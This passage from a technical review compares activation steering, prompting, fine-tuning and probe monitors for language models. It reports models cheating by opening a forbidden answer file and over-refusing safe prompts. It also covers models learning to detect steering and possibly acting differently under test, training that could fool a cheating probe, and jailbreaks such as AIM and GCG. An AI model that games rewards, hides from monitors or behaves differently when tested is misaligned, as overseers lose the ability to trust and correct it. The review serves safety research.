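Xenos and colleagues tested contrastive covariance steering, their method for removing confounds from a vector, in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They steered towards five concepts from AxBench and used follow-up questions that never named the subject, so the model had to identify it from earlier turns. They tuned every steering method on the first turn alone. The table shows the share of replies that a judge model rated as both fluent and expressing the concept. Linear-AcT is a rival method that transforms activations at several layers.

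| Method | First turn | Twentieth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 36% | 10% |

With their own method, the share of replies that expressed the steered concept rose from 95% to 98%, but by the last turn 18% of replies expressed the concept without being fluent. Replies steered with contrastive activation addition fell into repetition loops. With the system prompt, replies were fluent but drifted away from the concept. A developer would have needed to measure both concept expression and fluency to detect the problems with the best vector and the prompt.

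Steering can also fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a learned steering method, joined ten separate AxBench requests into one conversation. From the second turn on, the method's overall score was 0.65 points lower than on the same requests asked alone. The method had been trained only on single-turn answers. When half the training requests came after one to four unrelated turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 for the original version. Much of the fading therefore came from a lack of multi-turn training examples, which was easy to fix.

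Herbster and colleagues also found that constant steering produced a lot of repetition, both within replies and between them. They worked with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, using conversations of 5 turns for honesty and 10 for compassion, with a second copy of the model playing the user. Their two alternatives leave a token alone unless its position ρ along the direction is below a threshold m:

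- Steer-to-target moves the token to a fixed position typical of good answers.
- Steer-to-mirror reflects it across the threshold, to 2m − ρ at standard strength.

With a threshold of 3, the mirror rule moves a token from 1 to 5, but moves another from 2.9 to only 3.1. Both rules resemble activation capping, which raises low activations only to the minimum. Both rules kept the desired trait and produced much less repetition than constant steering. Once an answer is honest enough, further steering mostly damages the text, so it makes sense that the gap with constant steering widens as a conversation goes on.

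None of these conversations involved real users, who change the subject, argue and return hours later. Besides any change in the steering, the model itself may drift from its usual character, as Lu and colleagues observed.

### Models that recover from steering

A model may also undo some of the steering partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models to explain ordinary tasks while steering them towards unrelated subjects. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was explaining how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt scored 75 out of 100 for relevance, up from 0 for the first, although it contained an unrelated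 reference to optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The count includes only restarts stated in the text, so it would miss any unstated recoveries.

The model's own text explains most of the restarts, without the need to assume that the model detects the interference. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched test. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

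The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. While steering continued, the team scored the text's relevance at 8.7 with no help, 30.4 after a passage of on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text to continue from therefore accounts for roughly half the improvement. The rest might come from something inside the model that counteracts the steering, or the model's correction may just be a stronger cue than a generic passage.

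Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. A harmless-looking line in a system prompt could therefore weaken a control, which is another reason for developers to vary the system prompt in tests.

It's less clear how often models would correct themselves like this when steered on refusal or tone. The study used vectors unrelated to the question, at strengths that made the first attempt bad, whereas a politeness vector gives the model no obvious mistake to correct. The study did not test safety vectors, but Zeng and colleagues saw gpt-oss-20b change course in its reasoning when steering pushed it towards harmful content, so self-correction is possible even without an absurd change of subject.

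### Models that notice steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether models can report that someone has changed their activations. They added concept vectors, such as one for London, at the last token of the prompt in seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without special training, the models reported the change in 0% to 8% of cases. After fine-tuning on 500 concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts and named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported a change on unsteered prompts.

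The trained models detected a particular family of vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate stayed high for vectors that pointed in similar directions to the training vectors, but fell to 1% for vectors from principal component analysis, whose cosine similarity with the training vectors was only 0.29.

Training the models to detect steering did not make them more resistant to it. The team steered five models towards specific wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often after detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of the increase arose because the original models often produced gibberish at high steering strengths, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent. Detection training also raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23%, without any steering.

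Current models are therefore unlikely to produce text saying they are being steered when the steering is ordinary, and a developer adjusting tone has little reason to worry about this. The finding matters more for safety tests that use steering to see what a model would do in some situation. If a model can learn to detect the steering, it could also learn to behave differently during the test.

### Reusing a vector after an update

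An update can change the weights that a vector was built for. In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe.
- ORPO, a preference method, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

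The two fine-tuning methods used the same 20,000 prompts. ORPO needed pairs, so it used a different set of 11,179. Some of the differences in its results may therefore come from the data rather than the method.

For each trained model, the team extracted a refusal direction by difference in means. All three training methods produced directions that differed from the base model's and from one another. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were the most alike. In Gemma, their cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.72 over the later layers.

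The team also looked for the parts of each model that produce a refusal. They replaced activations from a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one and measured how much the preference for refusing changed. In Llama, the largest effect came from a single attention head after supervised fine-tuning, and from one MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) after reasoning-augmented training. ORPO spread the effect over several MLP blocks. In Qwen3-8B, MLP blocks had the largest effects under every training method.

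These differences affected steering. For Gemma and Qwen, the team added the refusal direction at two sets of five layers. "Recognition" layers are where the direction is largest relative to the activations, and "execution" layers are where replacing activations changes refusal most. The table shows the drop in attack success rate, in percentage points, on 250 disguised harmful prompts.

| Model and training | Recognition layers | Execution layers |
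|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supervised | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemma, reasoning-augmented | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen, supervised | 28.2 | 10.8 |

The best layers for steering also changed. In Gemma, the recognition layers were 27 to 31 after supervised fine-tuning and 22 to 26 after reasoning-augmented training. A developer who switched from the first model to the second but kept using layers 27 to 31 would be steering at two of the second model's execution layers. Steering at the execution layers as a group was less than a third as effective as steering at the recognition layers.

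How much general ability was lost depended more on the model than on the training method. Gemma's MMLU scores held steady under steering. Qwen's collapsed under steering at the recognition layers, so some of its 28-point safety gain may come from broken answers. Llama did worst. On a sample of 200 four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%, the version trained with supervised fine-tuning got 35.5% right without steering, 16.5% at strength 5 and none at strength 10.

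Steering could also reduce excessive refusals that training had introduced. After ORPO, Gemma refused 31.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Steering it away from refusal reduced this to 20.4%, with only a marginal rise in attack success.

Nguyen and colleagues did not apply one version's vector to another, so we can only infer how well an old vector would work. At a cosine of 0.72, a push of 10 along the old direction moves the activation by 7.2 along the new one and by 6.9 at right angles to it. The intended effect would be weaker, and the movement at right angles could have side effects. But Cheng and colleagues found that different refusal vectors can work through much the same connections, so an old vector may still work despite a moderate cosine. The three methods were also alternative ways of training the same base model, which is a bigger change than most updates. A light fine-tune on harmless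 data may move the direction much less.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models towards saying that they suspected they were being tested. In base models, the layers that responded best were scattered. After supervised fine-tuning, steering worked at fewer layers, and these stayed stable in later checkpoints. A vector built after that stage may therefore need less retuning than one built before it.

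A new difference-in-means vector takes only minutes to compute, so the developer should extract the direction again after each update rather than assume the old one still works. The developer should then repeat the strength sweep and compare the old and new controls prompt by prompt. If the mean effect stays at +0.5 but the share of prompts where the effect goes the wrong way rises from 5% to 20%, the control has got worse.

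### From small models to large ones

Several results also hold in larger models. Tan and colleagues extended their comparison to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, and found that rankings of how easily each behaviour could be steered were highly correlated between every pair of models. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Herbster and colleagues raised honesty scores in Llama 3.3 70B to roughly 62 to 77 out of 100, despite a system prompt telling it to deceive, and repeated their experiments in the newer Qwen3.6-27B. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering can also have large effects in a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

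Some evidence also suggests that steering gets harder as models get larger. McKenzie and colleagues cite Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that contrastive activation addition was less effective in larger Llama 2 models. In McKenzie and colleagues' own study, the largest model recovered most often, but it was the only one of its size, so its architecture or training could be responsible. Nguyen and colleagues say their findings about training methods may not apply above 9 billion parameters. They add that earlier work on whether such circuits stay the same across sizes had mixed results and only covered models up to about 2.8 billion parameters.

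The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A rank correlation compares only the order of behaviours from easiest to hardest to steer, so it would be just as high if every effect were half as large in the bigger model. Small models are therefore reasonable for testing whether a behaviour is worth steering and which examples work best. But they're a poor guide to which steering strength and layer to use or how large the side effects will be, since all of these can differ greatly even between models of similar size.

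## Choosing between steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Even if a steering vector passes all these tests, prompting or fine-tuning may work better. Few studies compare the three approaches directly, because researchers mostly test steering methods against one another.

### One dataset, four methods

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares DPO with three steering methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. All four methods use the same 5,406 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. DPO trains the model to favour the safe answer over the unsafe one. The steering methods use the model's activations on the two answers. Contrastive activation addition and probe-based steering turn these activations into fixed vectors, while flow-based steering trains a small network to predict which way an activation should move to resemble one from a safe answer.

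The flow method moves each activation in three steps, and each step is

h ← h + (T/3) · f(h, t)

where T sets how far the activation travels in total and t records how far along it is. With T = 0.7, a prediction of (3, 0) moves the activation by 0.7 along the first coordinate. The network then makes a new prediction from the new position, so different activations can take different paths.

The team tested each model on harmful requests using two jailbreaks. AIM is a role-play script, and refusal suppression is an instruction to avoid the usual refusal phrases. They measured over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts. Each cell is the average over the three models, before and after a further round of harmless fine-tuning.

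| Method | AIM success | Refusal-suppression success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

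Before the extra fine-tuning, DPO stopped nearly all the attacks, flow-based steering stopped some of them, and the two fixed vectors did essentially nothing.

DPO's rise in over-refusal comes almost entirely from the smallest model, which refused 47.6% of the safe prompts before DPO and 69.2% after. In Llama, DPO stopped every attack of both kinds, and over-refusal fell from 10.8% to 8.8%. The smallest model also accounts for the capability loss from flow-based steering. Its MMLU score fell from 57.6% to 43.2%, while the other two models stayed within about a point of their original scores. DPO lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 points on average and did not change scores on school mathematics.

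### How hard the vectors pushed

The near-zero effects for two well-known methods are suspicious, because the steering strength may have been too low. Guan and colleagues scaled both fixed vectors to length 1 and added them at strength 1 in every model. They used 64 harmful prompts to choose the layer from four candidates per model, but they didn't tune the strength. Itai and colleagues used strengths of 16 and 32 for directions of the same length.

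Low steering strength only partly explains these results. A later sweep raised the strength to 4, and contrastive activation addition in the smallest model lowered attack success from 60.6% to 51.4% at best. At layer 16 in Llama, strengthening the vector, which was meant to make the model safer, made it refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often. Attack success rose from 38.8% to 61.8%, and over-refusal fell from 11.5% to 2.0%.

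The data probably explains this poor result. A refusal vector normally comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones at the end of the prompt. Guan and colleagues instead compared safe and unsafe answers to the same request at the last token of the finished text. A safe answer need not be a refusal, and whether the model refuses is determined long before that token. Using the same data for every method probably also favoured DPO, which was designed for pairs of good and bad answers.

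A better vector would have changed the result, but might not have improved it. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, an ordinary refusal vector stopped the attacks but made Llama refuse nearly everything. The comparison leaves out the steering methods that handled this tradeoff well, such as AlphaSteer, and runs flow-based steering at a fixed setting. At layer 31 of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, raising T from 0.7 to 1.5 cut attack success from 26.3% to 17.2% with no rise in over-refusal, but at layer 24 the same change raised attack success from 37.6% to 48.0%.

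In the study, DPO beat untuned steering by a wide margin. The gap is large enough that DPO would probably beat tuned flow-based steering too. It is still unclear whether DPO beats a good gated refusal control.

### After harmless fine-tuning

A steering vector is separate from the model's weights, so it might still work after an update that erases safety training. To test this, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions, then reapplied the old vectors without recomputing them or repeating DPO.

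DPO's protection weakened more than that of flow-based steering under AIM and slightly less under refusal suppression, but DPO was still safer on average under both. Results varied widely by model. After the update on harmless data, AIM succeeded against the DPO-trained models 2.9% of the time in Llama, 41.0% in the small Qwen and 86.9% in the large one. AIM's success rate against the unprotected large Qwen also rose, from 23.3% to 96.2%, after the same update, so the large Qwen's DPO training was not especially weak.

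Whether flow-based steering still worked after the update depended on the layer. In Llama, the AIM jailbreak's success rate fell from 15.3% to 9.9% with steering at layer 16, but rose from 7.7% to 71.2% with steering at layer 8. Layer 8 had looked better before the update, so a developer can't use pre-update results to pick the layer where steering will last.

In practice, a developer would extract a new vector. Rerunning DPO takes longer but is still feasible. The finding matters most for open-weight models, where the person doing the harmless fine-tuning may not know that there was any safety training to repeat.

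### Small datasets

Guan and colleagues argue for steering when safety data are scarce. They varied the number of pairs for Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured how often refusal suppression succeeded. Without any protection, it succeeded 34.9% of the time.

| Pairs | DPO | Flow-based steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
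| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Flow-based steering performs better up to about 500 pairs, then stops improving. Even at its best, a quarter of the attacks still succeed, so both options work poorly for a developer with 200 pairs.

The training schedule may explain some of flow-based steering's lead over DPO on small datasets. DPO used batches of 256 pairs and two passes through the data, so it made about two weight updates on 100 pairs, compared with more than 40 on the full set. Flow-based steering used small batches and ten passes, so it made over 100 updates on the same 100 pairs. DPO might do much better on small datasets with longer training.

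Data quality mattered more than quantity for both methods. On the original dataset, which includes pairs without a clear contrast between safe and unsafe, DPO needed all 63,094 pairs to get down to 9.9%. The 5,406 clean pairs, less than a tenth as many, gave far better results. A developer short of data should probably work on writing better pairs before choosing an algorithm.

### Fine-tuning against over-refusal

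Safety fine-tuning, like uniform steering, tends to raise both refusal rates together. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace this to how training spreads from one prompt to another. If a model trains on refusing prompt x, the change in its tendency to refuse another prompt x′ is roughly

change in refusal on x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similarly the model's weights affect its outputs on the two prompts. The team measured K between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes throughout ordinary safety fine-tuning. It was high at the start and stayed high, so each lesson in refusing the first kind was also a lesson in refusing the second.

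Discernment via contrastive refinement adds a training stage before safety fine-tuning. This stage uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, along with 500 harmful prompts. It trains the layers up to a middle layer to move the two groups' activations apart, and keeps the later layers frozen. Ordinary safety fine-tuning follows, with 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals.

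The team compared this with two steering methods applied after the same safety fine-tuning. Surgical removes a false-refusal direction, while SCANS uses a classifier to decide how to apply refusal vectors. The team tuned the strengths of both methods, which makes this a fairer test of steering than one with every strength fixed at 1.

In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless prompts that look harmful that the model answered, averaged over the four benchmarks not used in training. The second is the percentage of harmful prompts that got a safe response.

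| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning only | 78 / 72 | 72 / 95 | 82 / 93 |
| Surgical | 68 / 78 | 88 / 93 | 79 / 91 |
| SCANS | 88 / 65 | 83 / 94 | 88 / 88 |
| Contrastive refinement first | 88 / 81 | 88 / 94 | 92 / 91 |

The contrastive stage did well in all three models. Each steering method roughly matched it on harmless prompts in one model, though SCANS made that model much less safe in the process. A developer who can't retrain could reasonably try both steering methods and keep the better one.

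Surgical's answers were also worse in ways the refusal counts don't measure. In Qwen2.5-7B, a judge model preferred them to those of the ordinary safety-tuned model only 35.7% of the time, against 45.8% for the contrastive method. But the contrastive method lowered Llama 3's scores by 5 points on a hard science exam and 6 on another set of science questions, while the steering methods lowered them by at most 1. Lu, Xu and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is unreliable.

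### Steering against a prompt

None of these comparisons includes a system prompt, the option that requires the fewest resources. In AxBench, the 2025 benchmark that Xenos and colleagues drew on, prompting did better than fine-tuning and every steering method tested at bringing a given concept into a model's answers.

Steering has since improved with newer methods. Xenos and colleagues' method beat a system prompt in long conversations, while plain contrastive activation addition did far worse than either. *Steer like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) presents a form of steering designed to mimic prompting. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* cites their finding that the effect of steering varies substantially with the layer and token position. This may partly explain why one fixed vector, added equally to every token, often works less well than a written instruction.

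Prompting still works better than steering for some everyday requests, such as the requests for short answers in a chosen language that Kang and colleagues tested. A well-written prompt is therefore the baseline for judging a steering vector that adjusts tone or format.

### Adding the vector during training

A developer can also combine steering with fine-tuning. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains, then removes the vector before release. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, but a more direct explanation is that the vector already moves the model's activations toward the trait, so training shifts the weights less in that direction.

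Suppose that fitting some flawed training data requires the activations to move 5 units along the sycophancy direction. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 5. If the developer adds a steering vector that supplies 3 units during training, the weights only have to supply the other 2. Removing the vector afterwards leaves the model 2 units more sycophantic instead of 5. Real training is less tidy, but the vector still reduces the pressure on the weights to encode the trait.

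This limited the traits in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic checked for side effects only with MMLU. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. It then tests the models on harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table shows the results for hallucination.

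| Model | Attack success, strength 0 → 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector had little of its intended effect. Most of the change in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. MMLU and coherence scores barely changed, so a developer who ran only these usual checks would not have noticed that refusal had changed.

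Much of this seems to come from the training data. Without steering, models trained on the hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on the sycophancy data (61% against 8% in Llama). Training on invented answers may teach a model never to decline, and adding the hallucination vector to its activations may produce some of the same tendency. This would fit the overlap that Son, Kim and colleagues found between refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety.

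The team measured XSTest compliance only on unsafe prompts, so the result doesn't show whether steering improved safety without making the models more cautious about safe prompts too. Compliance on the unsafe prompts also levelled off at roughly 25% to 30% in the smaller Qwen and 37% to 43% in the larger one, far above the HarmBench figures.

With the sycophancy vector, the effects were smaller and varied across benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench score did not change, a second benchmark improved from 67% to 61%, and compliance on XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Every figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be noise, but the drops of 39 to 85 points on HarmBench are surely too large for that.

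Persona vectors can also help before training starts. Anthropic used them to score training examples by how strongly each one activated a trait, and the scores predicted which data would make a model worse. Some of the flagged examples had passed a judge model's screening. For instance, examples in which the model answered a vague question anyway promoted hallucination. If a developer can remove the bad examples, there is less need to steer the model during training to prevent these traits.

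### Rewards from internal probes

Reinforcement learning gives a model a score for each attempt at a task and adjusts the weights to raise the score. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, adds a probe's reading to that score. In its simplest form,

reward = task score − λ × probe score

where the probe detects an unwanted pattern, such as cheating, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose cheating always earns a task score of 1 and a probe score of 0.9, while honest work earns 0.6 on average and a probe score of 0.05. With λ = 0.2, cheating is worth 0.82 and honesty 0.59, so training still favours cheating. Above λ = 0.47 or so, honesty pays better.

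Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave models maths puzzles along with a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught the models to open it almost every time. With the probe penalty, they almost never did. The team then trained both models on chess problems. The model that had learned to cheat on maths opened the answer file 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the model trained with the penalty. Penalising a sycophancy probe also made a model less agreeable.

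These are the company's own results, on models roughly 1/300th the size of the largest ones. A well-known danger is that training can lower the penalty without reducing the cheating, by changing the internal pattern until the probe no longer detects it. The developer would then lose a monitor and still have the problem. The puzzle result avoids this objection because anyone can see whether a model opened a file, but there is no such clear outside check for sycophancy.

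*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post, argues that a probe used in training doesn't have to be perfect if honest work is easier to learn than fooling the probe, because training takes the easiest route to a higher reward. The author is more worried about methods that regularly retrain the probe. Goodfire's Thomas Fel told Booth that recalibrating a probe could bring a lost pattern back into view. That is reassuring for monitoring after training, but repeated recalibration during training is what worries the author.

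Goodfire had earlier applied the idea to hallucination in *Features as Rewards* (2026), which proposes using a probe's confidence as a reward for open-ended answers. This reward takes little compute, but it depends on the probe's confidence tracking whether a claim is true. Goodfire's summary of the paper reports fewer hallucinations without unwanted side effects, and says the probe still worked as a monitor after training. If these results hold up, providing rewards may be a better use for truth directions than steering, since Ying and colleagues found truth much easier to read than to steer.

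### Writing a direction into the weights

Many organisations take a safety-trained model and fine-tune it for medicine or law, and some of its refusals disappear along the way. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair this with a refusal direction, r, from the original model. They write it into the weights once instead of adding it at every token. If h is what one part of a layer would normally output, the edited weights output

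h′ = h + α(r · Πh)r

Here Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts. With r = (0.6, 0.8), α = 0.5 and a Π that keeps the first coordinate, a harmful prompt with h = (4, 3) gets a push of 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 towards refusal, while a harmless one with h = (0.5, 3) gets 0.15. The strength of the push varies with the prompt, without any test at run time. But the edit can only amplify a signal that is already there, so a harmful prompt with no component in those directions gets no push.

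| Model and specialism | GCG attack success | Harmful requests within the specialism |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medical | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, medical | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

GCG is an automated attack that uses the model's own weights to find text that gets past its refusals. The repair works very well in Gemma but inconsistently in Llama. Scores for knowledge of each model's specialist field changed by at most 3.3 points. The repair's largest side effect was in the finance version of Gemma, which lost 5 points on a reading test.

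False refusals rose by at most 1.3 points, but this was measured only on Alpaca instructions, which are an easy test. The comparison with rival methods also looks doubtful. Chhabra and colleagues report that conditional steering raised false refusals on these instructions by 56 to 66 points, while Lee and colleagues, who invented the method, measured rises of at most 2.2 points on the same kind of prompt. The two studies used different models, but a gap that large suggests that the gate was badly set in one of them.

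Recomputing a vector after an update does not always improve it. In a simpler version of the edit on the medical Llama, the original model's direction cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's own direction cut it only to 25%. If fine-tuning has damaged the behaviour, the original model's vector may work better, so it makes sense to try both.

### Blocking answers that a probe flags

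The last combination leaves the model unchanged and checks its output. Guan and colleagues trained a linear probe to score each token for harm, averaged the scores over every run of 16 tokens, and used the highest average as the answer's score. If that score crossed a threshold, the system replaced the answer with a standard refusal.

Harmless fine-tuning raised average attack success on the DPO-trained Qwen2.5-14B from 5.8% to 50.0%. Blocking cut it to 4.2%, but the model refused four more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which raised over-refusal from 10.8% to 12.4%. Having the model rewrite a flagged answer worked just as well as blocking. Turning up flow-based steering whenever the probe raised an alarm worked less well, and at some thresholds it made things worse.

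This is the study's most impressive safety result, but it doesn't depend on reading activations. On a smaller model, Qwen3Guard, a separate model that reads only text, did the blocking as well or slightly better, with fewer false alarms. The probe's main advantage is that it needs about 750,000 times less computation than Qwen3Guard when it reads activations the model has already computed. The blocking experiment lost that advantage because the team ran each finished answer through a separate 32-billion-parameter model to get the activations. Also, none of the attackers adapted to the probe.

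### Access, cost and undoing a change

| | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning | Probe and blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text only | Activations | Weights, or a provider's training service | Activations |
| Data | None, beyond tests | Dozens to thousands of examples | Often thousands of examples | 20,000 labelled answers in Guan and colleagues' probe |
| Cost per answer | Extra text to read | Tiny for a fixed vector | None | Tiny on the model's own activations |
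| Undoing it | Delete the text | Set the strength to zero | Load the old weights | Switch it off |
| What an auditor sees | Plain language | A list of numbers and a strength | Changes spread across the weights | A log of flagged answers |

Steering with a fixed vector adds negligible computation. In GPT-2-XL, it takes 1,600 additions per token, while the model itself needs about 3 billion operations. Flow-based steering needs more, and its network in Llama-3.1-8B would add very roughly 2% to the computation per token if it runs on every token. Most teams will probably spend more on engineering than on this extra computation, because their serving software has to support the intervention and they have to rerun safety tests whenever a setting changes.

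Steering's best feature is that it is reversible, which lets one set of weights serve users with different settings. But a steering vector is only somewhat easier to audit than a fine-tuned model. An auditor can switch the vector off and compare the answers, but can't tell what else it does by looking at the 4,000 numbers in it.

### What developers have documented

The clearest public evidence of production use is for reading activations rather than changing them. Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Guan and colleagues cite *Building production-ready probes for Gemini*, published by Google researchers in 2026, among work showing how probes can fail when real traffic differs from the training data. Goodfire rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies, but this doesn't show whether any of them steer a model that the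 public uses.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 only for research, which is not evidence that customers are talking to a steered model.

### Matching the method to the case

For tone, length and format, the system prompt is a sensible first thing to try. It takes an afternoon to test, anyone can read it, and it often works better than steering vectors. Steering is worth trying if the prompted style fades over long conversations, or if the product needs a setting that users can turn up and down.

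To make a model resist harmful requests, a developer with a few thousand good preference pairs should fine-tune it with DPO, which has the best results here, and add a monitor in case a later update undoes the training. A developer with only API access can still use a text monitor.

The right fix for over-refusal depends on whether a team controls the model's training. A team that does its own safety fine-tuning can first separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. If the team is using a finished model, it should try gated steering or removing a false-refusal direction, and should read the model's answers as well as count refusals.

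Someone who has taken over a specialised model with damaged refusals, and has no safety data for its field, could write the original model's refusal direction back into the weights. This method needs tuning for each model, and its results on Llama 2 are mixed enough that blocking may be the safer first step.

None of these methods eliminates hallucination. A developer who can train the model should first check the training data for examples of confident guessing, which seem to harm more than just accuracy. A developer who can't train it should start by withholding the answers that a detector flags, which is simpler than steering and leaves the other answers unchanged.
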